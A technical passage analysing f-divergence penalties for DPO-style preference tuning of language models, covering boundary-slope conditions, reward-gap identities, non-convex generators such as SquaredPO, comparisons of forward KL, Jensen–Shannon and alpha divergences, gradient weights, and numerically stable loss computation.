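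Pipano and colleagues do not assume that f is convex. Two of their examples come from half the squared log-ratio, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 for estimating KL divergence from samples. Averaging it over responses from the reference policy gives the generator ½(log u)². Its derivative, (log u)/u, falls to minus infinity at zero, so this generator is DPO-inducing even though it is concave for u above e. Averaging the same quantity over responses from the policy being tuned gives the generator ½u(log u)². Its derivative, ½(log u)² + log u, rises to plus infinity at zero because the squared term outgrows log u, so this generator is not DPO-inducing. Restoring a tiny amount of probability to a dropped response adds more to the penalty than any reward can offset.

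If f is not convex, the divergence may be negative and there may be several optimal policies. If f is DPO-inducing, the gap identity holds at each optimal policy, but a policy that satisfies the identity need not be optimal. Inferring optimality from the identity requires f' to be monotonic.

### Moving a small amount of probability

Both directions of the theorem rest on comparing a policy with a slightly different one. To see why an unbounded average slope is enough, suppose that a policy gives response y zero probability, and move a small amount ε to it from a response y' that has some. Write t = ε/π_ref(y) for the new ratio of y. Per unit of probability moved, the objective changes by approximately

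r(y) − r(y') − β (f(t) − f(0))/t + β f'(u(y')).

The first, second and last terms are fixed. If the average slope has no lower bound, the third term outweighs them for some small t, so the transfer improves the policy. A policy that gives a response zero probability is therefore never optimal. When f(0) is infinite, this follows immediately because such a policy has an infinite penalty.

Under reverse KL the average slope is log t. Suppose the reward of y₁ in the running example is −10, and start from the best policy that gives y₁ zero probability, which is about (0, 0.356, 0.644). Moving probability from y₂ to y₁ loses 11 units of reward per unit moved, but it raises reward minus penalty as long as the amount moved is below about 0.00003. Allowing y₁ some probability raises the best possible reward minus penalty by only about 0.00001. The gap identity for y₁ is still exact, but it depends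 on this tiny probability.

For the other direction, suppose that the average slope has a lower bound near zero. Pipano and colleagues construct a problem whose optimal policy gives some responses zero probability. They take n responses with equal reference probabilities, and give one a high reward and the rest a reward of zero. Suppose a policy moves all the probability of another response to the favoured one. Each unit of probability moved gains the high reward and raises the penalty by at most a fixed amount. This amount depends on the lower bound on the average slope near zero and the largest value of f' over the range of ratios that the favoured response can reach. If the reward is high enough, every such transfer is an improvement, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the favoured response.

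For three equally likely responses, β = 1 and the generator (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2), their construction gives one response a reward of about 2.95. A reward of 2 log 2, about 1.39, is already enough to make the policy drop the other two.

### What failure implies

A generator that is not DPO-inducing fails for at least one combination of rewards, reference policy and β, but not necessarily for all of them. Pipano and colleagues write that the problem becomes intractable when the boundary slope is not minus infinity, which is too strong if taken to cover every case. In the example at the start, raising β from 1 to 2 changes the optimal policy from (0, 0.233, 0.767) to about (0.150, 0.343, 0.507). Every response now has positive probability, so every ν is zero and the identity recovers both reward gaps exactly. The same is true for any β above about 1.357.

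For a strictly convex generator with a finite boundary slope, a simple condition is enough to keep every response. The highest-reward response has a ratio of at least 1, because the ratios average to 1 under the reference policy and rise with the reward. λ is therefore at most the highest reward minus β f'(1). It follows that the policy drops nothing if

highest reward − lowest reward < β[f'(1) − f'(0)],

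where f'(0) stands for the boundary slope. In the example the bracket is log 2, so the condition guarantees safety when β exceeds about 2.89. The actual threshold is lower because the condition ignores the reference probabilities.

Conversely, if a prompt's responses have unequal rewards, the optimal policy π gives the worst response zero probability once β is small enough. The ratio π(y*)/π_ref(y*) for the best response y* cannot exceed 1/π_ref(y*), so any response whose reward is below the highest by at least β[f'(1/π_ref(y*)) − f'(0)] gets zero probability.

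Developers of language models can rarely check the safe condition in advance, because it depends on the lowest reward over every possible string, including nonsense. A preference data set contains only a few responses per prompt, so it doesn't show how low the reward goes elsewhere. If the boundary slope is minus infinity, the identity holds without this check.

### Why the penalty must separate by response

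λ would cancel under any differentiable penalty, since it comes from the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The f-divergence contributes something else. It is a sum with one term per response, so its derivative with respect to π(y) is f'(u(y)) and involves no other response. That makes the reward gap computable from two probabilities. It also means that the identity is the same whether or not the penalty covers other responses, a weakness that Pipano and colleagues connect to likelihood displacement.

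The table compares several penalties, assuming that the optimal policy gives both responses positive probability.

| Penalty | Derivative with respect to π(y) | Can two responses give the reward gap? |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence | f'(u(y)) | yes |
| Rényi divergence of order a | a u(y)^(a−1)/((a − 1)S), with S = Σ π_ref u^a | no, S covers all responses |
| Separable Bregman divergence | θ'(π(y)) − θ'(π_ref(y)) | yes |
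| General Bregman divergence | G_y(π) − G_y(π_ref) | only if terms involving other responses cancel |

The Rényi divergence of order a is the logarithm of S divided by a − 1, for positive a other than 1. S itself is a sum over responses, but differentiating the logarithm divides every derivative by S. Subtraction then leaves

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β a[u_w^(a−1) − u_l^(a−1)]/((a − 1)S).

The unknown S multiplies the difference instead of being added to each term, so it does not cancel.

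At order 1/2, the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. With β = 1, the optimum for the running example is about (0.104, 0.163, 0.732), and S is about 0.833. Without S, the formula gives 0.833 for each of the two neighbouring reward gaps, instead of 1. If the reward of y₃ rises from 2 to 3, the formula without S gives 0.749 for the gap between y₁ and y₂, although their rewards haven't changed. The policy still determines the ratio between two reward gaps, because S cancels, but the Bradley–Terry model depends on the gaps themselves. A loss that ignored S would in effect use a different, unknown β for each prompt.

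Bregman divergences are another way to measure distance from the reference. For a convex function, they take the gap between its value at the policy and the value predicted by a straight-line approximation made at the reference. If the function is a sum Σ θ(π(y)), the reward gap becomes

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β[θ'(π(y_w)) − θ'(π_ref(y_w)) − θ'(π(y_l)) + θ'(π_ref(y_l))].

Setting θ(p) = p log p gives reverse KL, and the formula reduces to DPO's difference of log-ratios. Setting θ(p) = −log p gives the Itakura–Saito divergence. For the running example with β = 1, its optimal policy is about (0.383, 0.340, 0.277), and the formula returns both reward gaps of 1. This divergence would be awkward for language models because θ'(p) = −1/p, and a long response may have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, which makes θ' larger than 10⁵⁰ in magnitude. An f-divergence uses only the ratio of the policy's probability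 to the reference's, which can stay moderate even when both probabilities are tiny.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive Bregman penalties from the theory of proper losses, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. They confirm from the KKT conditions that λ cancels. For dropped responses, which the policy gives zero probability, they define utility as the reward plus the multiplier ν(y). For all other responses, utility equals the reward. They then model choices using utilities instead of rewards. The subtraction now works without any boundary condition, but it recovers the difference in utilities rather than rewards. In the f-divergence example at the start, this definition would give y₁ a utility of 0.425, although its reward is 0. Because the utility includes the multiplier, the original reward remains unknown.

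Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with at least three outcomes, the logarithmic loss is the only proper loss, up to constants, in which the loss for each outcome depends only on the probability predicted for that outcome. This theorem still allows separable Bregman penalties other than reverse KL, because such a penalty can correspond to a proper loss that also depends on the probabilities of other outcomes. For instance, the quadratic loss for outcome y is Σ π² − 2π(y), apart from a constant. The sum over all outcomes is the same for every y, so it cancels just as λ does. A penalty's derivative may therefore include an added term that depends on the whole policy, provided that the term is the same for all responses.

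### Steep regularisers in game theory

Game theorists call the boundary condition steepness. In their models, a player often chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, to maximise the expected score minus a penalty. This is the penalised problem with actions in place of responses. In *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) call a penalty steep if its gradient grows without limit as the strategy approaches any point where some action has zero probability. A player with a steep penalty always gives every action some probability. The quadratic penalty is not steep, so a player who uses it may give some actions zero probability. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also call a penalty decomposable if it is a sum of one term per action, which is the property that makes the reward gap above computable.

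Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, state the condition for decomposable penalties in the same form as here, as a derivative of minus infinity at zero. They also eliminate the normalising multiplier as the derivation of f-DPO does, by subtracting the KKT equalities of two actions with positive probability. They note that a steep penalty, such as negative entropy, can be finite at zero.

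A companion paper, *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), defines steepness by the absolute value of the derivative. For convex penalties the two definitions agree, because a convex function cannot have a slope of plus infinity at zero. They can differ for non-convex generators. For example, the slope of ½u(log u)² tends to plus infinity at zero, so this generator meets the absolute-value definition but is not DPO-inducing.

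Steepness also affects how quickly a player abandons bad actions. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm study players who update their strategies as scores accumulate. Under the entropy penalty, the probability of a dominated action (one that another strategy always beats) shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, whereas under non-steep penalties it reaches zero in finite time. Similarly, a language model tuned to the optimum of a DPO-inducing penalty can still produce any harmful response that the reference policy could, however low that response's finite reward.

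## What the invertibility of f' is needed for

Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that f' has an inverse, but the identity for the reward gap contains only f'. Their proof uses the inverse to solve the stationarity condition for the policy, then rearranges the same condition to obtain the reward, a step that needs no inverse. Deriving the f-DPO loss therefore doesn't require an invertible f'. The assumption matters for whether minimising the loss leads back to the optimal policy.

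Saying that f' is invertible combines three properties that do separate jobs.

| Property | What it provides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| f' exists at every positive ratio | A policy determines the reward gaps | Total variation, which has a corner at u = 1 |
| f' is strictly increasing | The reward gaps determine one policy | SquaredPO, discussed below |
| The range of f' extends high enough | A normalising multiplier λ exists | Forward KL on some infinite response sets |

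### From a policy to reward gaps

In the running example, the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has policy-to-reference ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5. If this policy is optimal with β = 1, each penalty implies particular reward gaps.

| Penalty | f'(u) for y₁, y₂, y₃ | Gap between y₁ and y₂ | Gap between y₂ and y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.084, 1, 1.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
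| Forward KL | −2.5, −1, −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.560, 0, 0.357 | 0.560 | 0.357 |

The calculation needs only one slope of f at each response's ratio, so it would still work if f' took the same value at two different ratios. At a corner, f has a range of slopes, so the policy only bounds the reward gap.

### From reward gaps to a policy

Now suppose we know the reward gaps but not the policy. A policy that matches them must satisfy f'(u(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β with the same λ for every response y. If f' is strictly increasing, each λ gives at most one ratio per response and, as before, at most one λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

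Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as noted earlier. The converse also holds, so policies and rewards match one to one, up to that constant. Assume a finite response set, a reference policy that gives every response positive probability, and a strictly convex, differentiable f with boundary slope −∞. Then:

- Every reward function has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy gives every response positive probability. Existence and uniqueness follow from the theorem of Latham and Moharrami, and the boundary slope rules out zeros.
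- Every policy π with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward function. Set r(y) = β f'(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The policy then meets the KKT conditions with λ = 0 and ν(y) = 0 for every response, and convexity makes these conditions sufficient.
- Two reward functions with the same optimal policy differ only by a constant, because each equals β f'(u(y)) plus a constant.

For example, forward KL with rewards (0, 1.5, 2.1) recovers the policy in the table. With λ = 2.5, the formula u = 1/(λ − r) gives ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and the probabilities sum to one.

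The missing constant can matter outside this problem. In Latham and Moharrami's problem, adding a constant to the rewards of the group with a guaranteed minimum changes whether a policy reaches that minimum, but does not change any comparison. They conclude that setting such a minimum requires a calibrated reward scale. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy avoids this difficulty, but is a different constraint.

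Strict monotonicity is also necessary for the match. Suppose that f'(a) = f'(b) for two different ratios a and b, and that a policy gives these ratios to two responses with the same small reference probability. Swapping the two responses' probabilities produces a different policy with the same total probability and the same value of f' at every response, so both policies imply the same reward gaps.

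If f' is continuous and never repeats a value, it is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. For a DPO-inducing f, it must be increasing, because f could not have a boundary slope of −∞ if f' were decreasing. So a DPO-inducing f with a continuous derivative has an invertible f' exactly when f is strictly convex.

### When the f-DPO loss has only one minimiser

The match between rewards and policies determines what f-DPO would learn from unlimited data. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses y and y', let P be the probability that the judge prefers y, and let the margin be m = β[f'(u(y)) − f'(u(y'))]. The expected loss for this pair is

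−P log σ(m) − (1 − P) log σ(−m).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − P, where P is the probability that y is preferred to y'. This derivative increases with m and is zero only when σ(m) = P. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P = σ(r(y) − r(y')), so the loss is lowest when the margin equals the true reward gap.

The penalised optimum gives every pair the correct margin, so it minimises the loss on all pairs. Any other minimiser would have to produce the same margins, but only one policy does, because the match is one-to-one. Under the conditions above, the penalised optimum is therefore the only minimiser of the f-DPO loss, provided the model can represent it.

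The data need not include every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. If judges compare y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃, adding the two gaps gives the gap between y₁ and y₃. Latham and Moharrami need a similar condition for rewards that are linear in a set of features, namely that the differences in features between responses span the whole feature space. Otherwise, several reward functions can fit the preferences equally well. Real preference data leaves out most responses, which a later section covers.

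When f'' is positive everywhere and the model can set each probability freely, the expected loss has no stationary point besides its unique minimiser at which training could stop. A small change in the policy that leaves all margins the same to first order must change f' by the same amount for every response, so it must raise every ratio or lower every ratio. The probabilities would then no longer sum to one. Every small nonzero change in the policy therefore changes some margin, and any small change in the margins can be produced by changing the policy. Because the loss is convex in the margins, some small change reduces it unless the policy is already at the minimum. This guarantee does not carry over directly to a neural network, which shares parameters between responses.

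### SquaredPO: one loss, several minimisers

Pipano and colleagues propose a loss without this guarantee, called SquaredPO. It is the f-DPO loss for f(u) = ½(log u)², the first of the two non-convex generators in the previous section. They chose this generator because it is DPO-inducing and has its minimum at u = 1, a property they propose as a defence against likelihood displacement. The resulting penalty is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else.

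The derivative is f'(u) = (log u)/u, so SquaredPO looks like DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β/u. When the probability of a preferred response falls, its effective β rises. Pipano and colleagues argue that this counteracts the fall.

The opposite happens at high ratios. The derivative rises to 1/e, about 0.368, at u = e and then falls towards zero, so u ≈ 1.296 and u ≈ 12.71 both give f'(u) = 0.2. For this f, the factor u f''(u) in the f-DPO gradient is (1 − log u)/u, which is negative above e. Once a preferred response is more than e times as likely as under the reference, its own term in the gradient pushes its probability down. A long response can easily reach this ratio. For 100 tokens, an average rise of 0.01 in log-probability per token is enough.

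An example with two responses shows the consequences. Let the reference probabilities be (0.001, 0.999), the rewards (0.2, 0) and β = 1. Write p for the probability of y₁. The margin is then

m(p) = f'(p/0.001) − f'((1 − p)/0.999).

It rises from minus infinity to about 0.370 at p ≈ 0.0027, falls to about 0.131 at p ≈ 0.050, and then rises without limit. It equals the true reward gap of 0.2 at three values of p.

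| Probability of y₁ | u₁ | f'(u₁) | f'(u₂) | Margin | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 1.295 | 0.1997 | −0.0003 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0142 | 14.25 | 0.1865 | −0.0135 | 0.2 | −0.0008 |
| 0.133 | 132.95 | 0.0368 | −0.1632 | 0.2 | 0.0046 |

All three policies match the judge's choice probabilities exactly, so they all minimise the expected loss, at about 0.688. Only the last maximises reward minus penalty. The derivative of reward minus penalty with respect to p is 0.2 − m(p), so p = 0.0013 is a local maximum and p = 0.0142 is a local minimum. The middle policy is worse than the reference policy, whose reward minus penalty is 0.0002. Preference data cannot distinguish the three policies, because their margins are identical.

 

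Training in small steps from the reference policy would stop at the first minimiser, p ≈ 0.0013, where the margin has risen from zero to 0.2. With a larger reward gap of 0.5, the loss has a single minimiser, at p ≈ 0.290, which is also the penalised optimum. But small steps would still stop at p ≈ 0.0027, where the margin reaches a local peak of 0.370, because moving in either direction raises the loss.

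With this generator and β = 1, the optimal probability of y₁ in the penalised problem jumps from 0.0012 to 0.100 as the reward gap grows past about 0.162. No reward gap makes a probability between these values optimal, but the f-DPO loss still assigns a reward gap to policies in this range, for example 0.239 at p = 0.01.

A developer may not want the penalised optimum. With a gap of 0.2, it makes y₁ 133 times as likely as before for a slight advantage in reward, because the penalty grows slowly at high ratios. Reverse KL would raise the probability only to 0.0012, close to where small steps on the SquaredPO loss would stop. That stopping point may well be the more sensible policy, but the penalised problem cannot justify it.

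This is consistent with Pipano and colleagues' theorem, which starts from an optimal policy and derives the loss. They do not claim that every minimiser of the loss is optimal, and they say their theory does not cover the behaviour of training. They do write that there seems to be no reason to require convexity once f is DPO-inducing and has its minimum at or above u = 1. The reason they consider for requiring it is that it keeps the divergence non-negative. The two-response example gives another reason, which is that without convexity, minimising the loss may not identify the optimal policy. Pipano and colleagues also assume that f is convex and f' is invertible when they explicitly describe the optimal policies of a related problem.

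### The upper limit of f' and infinite response sets

The range of f' affects whether any λ normalises the policy. If f' has a finite upper limit L, then λ cannot fall below the highest reward minus βL, as in the general solution. L is 0 for forward KL, log 2 for Jensen–Shannon and 1/α for the alpha family with α between 0 and 1. For reverse KL and Pearson chi-squared, f' has no upper limit.

On a finite response set, a solution still exists because the best response has positive reference probability and its ratio grows without limit as λ approaches its lower bound.

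An infinite set may have no best response with positive reference probability. Suppose that responses form a continuum and that, under the reference policy, their rewards have density 2(1 − r) on the interval from 0 to 1. Rewards close to 1 are then rare. Under forward KL, the optimal ratio would be β/(λ − r) with λ at least 1. The total probability is largest at λ = 1, where it equals

∫₀¹ 2(1 − r) · β/(1 − r) dr = 2β.

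If β is below one half, the total stays below one for every permitted λ, and no density is optimal.

With β = 1/4, for example, the formula at λ = 1 assigns only half of the probability. Placing the other half on responses with rewards above 0.9, in proportion to their reference probabilities, gives a reward minus penalty of about 0.502. Placing it on responses with rewards above 0.99 gives 0.525. Concentrating it on still higher rewards raises this value towards 0.528, a limit that no density attains.

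The same calculation for other penalties, with the generators used throughout, shows that a finite upper limit makes failure possible but not certain.

| Penalty | Upper limit of f' | When an optimal density exists in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | none | for every β |
| Pearson chi-squared | none | for every β |
| Alpha, α at most 1/2 | 1/α | for every β |
| Alpha, α = 3/4 | 4/3 | β at least about 0.329 |
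| Forward KL | 0 | β at least 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 | β at least about 0.712 |

Whether an optimal density exists also depends on the distribution of rewards. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, forward KL has an optimal density for every β, because the total probability grows without limit as λ falls to 1. Reverse KL can also lack an optimal density if rewards have no upper bound. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every β ≤ 1.

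A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length has a finite response set, so an optimal policy always exists. That policy can still concentrate heavily on one response. If we replace the continuum in the example with 10,000 equally likely responses, with rewards at evenly spaced quantiles of the same distribution, and set β = 1/4, forward KL gives nearly half the probability to the highest-reward response, while reverse KL gives it less than 0.1%. If the reward model has overrated that response, the mistake affects the forward KL optimum far more.

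## Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and alpha divergences: the cases that work

Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha divergences with α between 0 and 1 meet all the conditions from the last two sections. On a finite response set, the penalised optimum is therefore the only minimiser of each one's f-DPO loss, if comparisons connect all the responses and the model can represent the optimum. The optimal policy, and how training approaches it, depend on the divergence.

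### The formulas

The term β f'(u), known as the implicit reward, replaces the reward in the loss. At the optimum, it equals the true reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

| Divergence | Implicit reward, β f'(u) | Inverse of f' at s | Optimal policy π*(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −β/u | −1/s, for s < 0 | β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)) |
| Jensen–Shannon | β log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/(2 exp(−s) − 1), for s < log 2 | π_ref(y)/(2 exp((λ − r(y))/β) − 1) |
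| Alpha, α > 0 | β(1 − u^(−α))/α | (1 − αs)^(−1/α), for s < 1/α | π_ref(y)(1 + α(λ − r(y))/β)^(−1/α) |

In every row, f' goes to minus infinity as the ratio goes to 0, but at very different rates. At a ratio of 0.001, f' is −1,000 for forward KL, about −61 for the alpha divergence with α = 1/2, and about −6.2 for Jensen–Shannon. For reverse KL, using log u as f', it is −6.9.

The upper limits on f' cap the implicit reward. As a response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy, its implicit reward can rise by at most β under forward KL, β log 2 under Jensen–Shannon and β/α under an alpha divergence.

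The Jensen–Shannon row uses Wang and colleagues' generator. Doubling it to match the common scale changes the implicit reward to 2β log(2u/(1 + u)) and replaces β with 2β in the policy formula.

### The dividing line at α = 0

The alpha family is DPO-inducing exactly when α ≥ 0, a wider range than the interval 0 < α < 1 that Wang and colleagues name. Its generator is strictly convex for every α, since f''(u) = u^(−α−1) is positive, so the result depends on how the derivative f'(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α behaves as u falls to zero. For positive α, u^(−α) grows without limit, so f' tends to minus infinity. As α approaches 0, f' becomes log u, which also tends to minus infinity. For negative α, u^(−α) tends to zero, so f' tends to the finite number 1/α.

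| α | Divergence | f'(u) | Boundary slope | DPO-inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Pearson chi-squared, halved | u − 1 | −1 | no |
| 0 | Reverse KL | log u | −∞ | yes |
| 1/2 | Squared Hellinger distance, scaled | 2(1 − 1/√u) | −∞ | yes |
| 1 | Forward KL | 1 − 1/u | −∞ | yes |
| 2 | Neyman chi-squared, halved | (1 − 1/u²)/2 | −∞ | yes |

Reverse KL, the standard choice, is on the boundary at α = 0, but in practice the change across it is gradual. By the safe condition derived earlier, a negative α still keeps every response as long as the range of rewards is below β/|α|. With α = −0.1, the range must be below 10β. This limit grows without bound as α approaches zero from below, and at zero every response is kept regardless of the range of rewards.

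Sources differ on which end of the family α = 0 marks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1, so its α equals 1 minus the α used here. On the guide's scale, the condition for a DPO-style loss is α ≤ 1, and Pearson chi-squared is at 2. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which compares penalties in reinforcement learning, the divergence approaches forward KL as α rises, as it does in Wang and colleagues' work. The same is true in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in its open-source TRL library, which describes α as the exponent in a u^(−α) term. An α of 1/2 gives the same divergence in both conventions.

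### The optimal policies compared

This comparison uses the running example with β = 1 and puts every generator on the common scale, f''(1) = 1.

For Jensen–Shannon, the ratio of each response is k exp(r/2)/(2 − k exp(r/2)), where k = exp(−λ/2). The probabilities sum to one when k ≈ 0.544, or λ ≈ 1.216. For α = 1/2, the ratio is (1 + (λ − r)/2)^(−2), and λ is about 1.199.

| Penalty | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Expected reward | Entropy |
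|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 1.030 |
| Reverse KL | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 1.004 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 0.195 | 0.248 | 0.556 | 1.361 | 0.991 |
| Forward KL | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 | 1.353 | 0.985 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.569 | 1.382 | 0.979 |

The Jensen–Shannon ratios are about (0.374, 0.814, 2.844). Substituting them into 2 log(2u/(1 + u)) gives −1.216, −0.216 and 0.784, which recovers both reward gaps of 1.

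*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Jensen–Shannon as a compromise between the two KL divergences. This is true for y₁ and y₂, but Jensen–Shannon gives y₃ more probability than either KL divergence does. This happens because converting to equivalent reverse KL rewards multiplies small reward differences by (1 + u)/2 under the doubled Jensen–Shannon generator. Among responses with high ratios, this factor grows with u, as it does under forward KL, and favours the best response. Among responses with low ratios, it stays above 1/2, whereas the forward KL factor falls to zero, which keeps more probability on the worst responses. Jensen–Shannon therefore leaves the best response with more probability than reverse KL does, and gives the worst less than forward KL does.

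The guide also recommends forward KL when diversity matters most, but in this example forward KL has one of the lowest entropies (a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability) and reverse KL has the highest. The usual terms "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL describe how a model too simple to match a fixed target approximates it. When the divergence is a penalty, changing it changes the target itself, and the new target may not be more diverse.

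### When forward KL still concentrates

Forward KL does guarantee each response a minimum. Its multiplier λ equals the policy's expected reward plus β, so it is at most the highest reward plus β, and it always exceeds the highest reward. Let g be the amount by which a response's reward falls short of the best, divided by β. Then the formula u = β/(λ − r) implies

1/(1 + g) ≤ u < 1/g.

A response whose reward is 1 below the best therefore keeps at least half of its reference probability at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the default in TRL, it keeps between 9% and 10% of that probability. The lower bound holds for any reward, but it falls as the gap grows relative to β. The best response receives the probability that the others lose.

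In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) use this effect to explain why a fixed penalty may not keep a model's reasoning varied. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. They group a model's attempts into strategies, sets of attempts that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They treat the choice among strategies during an early stretch of training as the penalised problem with fixed rewards, so the formulas for responses also apply to strategies.

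Let Δ be the reward gap between the best option and the second best. Under forward KL, every other option has λ − r > Δ, so its probability is below β π_ref/Δ. Adding these up gives

probability outside the best option < β(1 − π_ref(best))/Δ.

If Δ is large compared with β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one option. For Jensen–Shannon, we can show this by comparing the optimum with a policy that always picks the best option. The halved form of the divergence that Huang and colleagues use never exceeds log 2, so the optimum saves at most β log 2 in penalty. Its expected reward can be lower by no more than that saving, so it puts at most β log 2/Δ of its probability on the other options.

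In the running example Δ is 1, and at β = 0.1 the forward KL bound is 8%. The table gives the actual probability outside y₃, again with f''(1) = 1 throughout.

| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | How it shrinks as β/Δ falls towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 43.4% | 5.4% | in proportion to β/Δ |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 44.4% | 1.5% | in proportion to (β/Δ)² |
| Jensen–Shannon | 43.1% | 0.17% | like exp(−Δ/(2β)) |
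| Reverse KL | 47.1% | 0.007% | like exp(−Δ/β) |

Forward KL also concentrates, but more slowly than the others here. Huang and colleagues call Jensen–Shannon extremely vulnerable to large rewards. This is partly due to their choice of scale, since their halved generator has f''(1) = 1/4 and so imposes a quarter of the penalty near the reference. In the example at β = 1, their version leaves only about 4.5% of the probability outside y₃, compared with 43.1% for the version with f''(1) = 1.

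The ranking in the table depends on a clear reward gap between the best option and the rest. When thousands of responses have nearly equal rewards, as in the 10,000-response example earlier, forward KL can favour the single best one far more than reverse KL does. This is because forward KL limits how far a response's probability can fall, but puts no comparable limit on how far the best response's probability can rise.

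### Gradient weights

The optimal policy does not show how training reaches it. In the gradient of the f-DPO loss, each response's log-probability has weight u f''(u). This is the rate at which f' changes with the log-ratio ℓ = log u, because

d f'(e^ℓ)/dℓ = e^ℓ f''(e^ℓ) = u f''(u).

For forward KL, f''(u) = 1/u², so the weight is 1/u. For Jensen–Shannon, f''(u) = 1/u − 1/(1 + u) = 1/(u(1 + u)), so the weight is 1/(1 + u). For the alpha family, f''(u) = u^(−α−1), so the weight is u^(−α).

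| Penalty | Weight | u = 0.1 | u = 1 | u = 10 | u = e⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(1 + u) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | u^(−1/2) | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 | 22,026 |
| Forward KL | 1/u | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 485 million |

The last column is a realistic case for a language model because the ratio applies to whole responses. A 200-token response reaches e⁻²⁰ if its average log-probability per token falls by 0.1.

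DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The other three penalties give more weight to whichever response has the lower ratio. Once a pair is ranked correctly, this is the rejected response, and its weight is larger by a factor of u_w/u_l under forward KL, (u_w/u_l)^α under an alpha divergence and (1 + u_w)/(1 + u_l) under Jensen–Shannon. Hugging Face notes that even ordinary DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses rather than raising preferred ones. These penalties strengthen that tendency. They also put more weight on a preferred response as its probability falls, but the rejected response still gets more weight while its ratio is lower.

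The upper limits on f' have a similar effect. Suppose β = 0.1 and the true reward gap is 2, so a judge prefers the better response 88% of the time. DPO can produce this margin by raising the preferred response's log-ratio by 20, by lowering the rejected response's by 20, or by any combination of the two. The losses from the other divergences cannot produce it by raising the preferred response's log-ratio alone.

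| Penalty | Most that raising the preferred response can add to the margin | Log-ratio of the rejected response that gives a margin of 2 if the preferred one stays at its reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | no limit | −20 |
| Jensen–Shannon, f''(1) = 1/2 | 0.07 | −20.7 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 0.2 | −4.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | −3.0 |

Under forward KL, a small change in the policy produces a large margin, at which point the loss's gradient nearly vanishes. For example, if a preferred response is at its reference probability, a rejected one is at 1% of its own, and β = 0.1, the coefficient on the rejected response's log-probability, β σ(−m) u f''(u), is about 0.0005 under forward KL and 0.039 under reverse KL. Forward KL has therefore almost stopped separating the pair at a point where DPO, which uses reverse KL, is still pushing them apart.

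When the policy ranks a pair wrongly, the coefficient can instead become very large. If the preferred response has a log-ratio of −20 and the rejected one is at its reference probability, σ(−m) is almost 1 and the coefficient on the preferred response under forward KL is about 49 million. A few such pairs can determine the direction of a training step.

With Wang and colleagues' generator, the Jensen–Shannon loss is almost the same as the DPO loss when both responses are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. At such low ratios u, log(2u/(1 + u)) is close to log u + log 2, and the constant log 2 cancels in the margin. Near the reference, the Jensen–Shannon loss has half the gradient of the DPO loss, and at high ratios its gradient approaches zero.

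### Computing the losses from log-probabilities

Training code has the log-probability of each response, summed over its tokens, under the policy and under the reference, and ℓ is the first minus the second. Computing u = exp(ℓ) before applying f' can cause overflow or underflow, so it is better to write f' directly in terms of ℓ.

| Penalty | f' in terms of ℓ, without constants that cancel | Behaviour at very negative ℓ |
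|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ℓ | safe |
| Jensen–Shannon | log σ(ℓ) | safe with a built-in log-sigmoid function |
| Alpha | −expm1(−αℓ)/α | overflows below about −89/α |
| Forward KL | −exp(−ℓ) | overflows below about −89 |

The Jensen–Shannon formula follows from u/(1 + u) = σ(ℓ). Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log σ(ℓ_w) − β log σ(ℓ_l)).

The function expm1(z) computes exp(z) − 1 without losing accuracy when z is close to zero, which matters for small α and early in training. The overflow limits apply to 32-bit numbers. If the values for both responses in a pair overflow, the margin becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and the resulting gradient can ruin the model's parameters.

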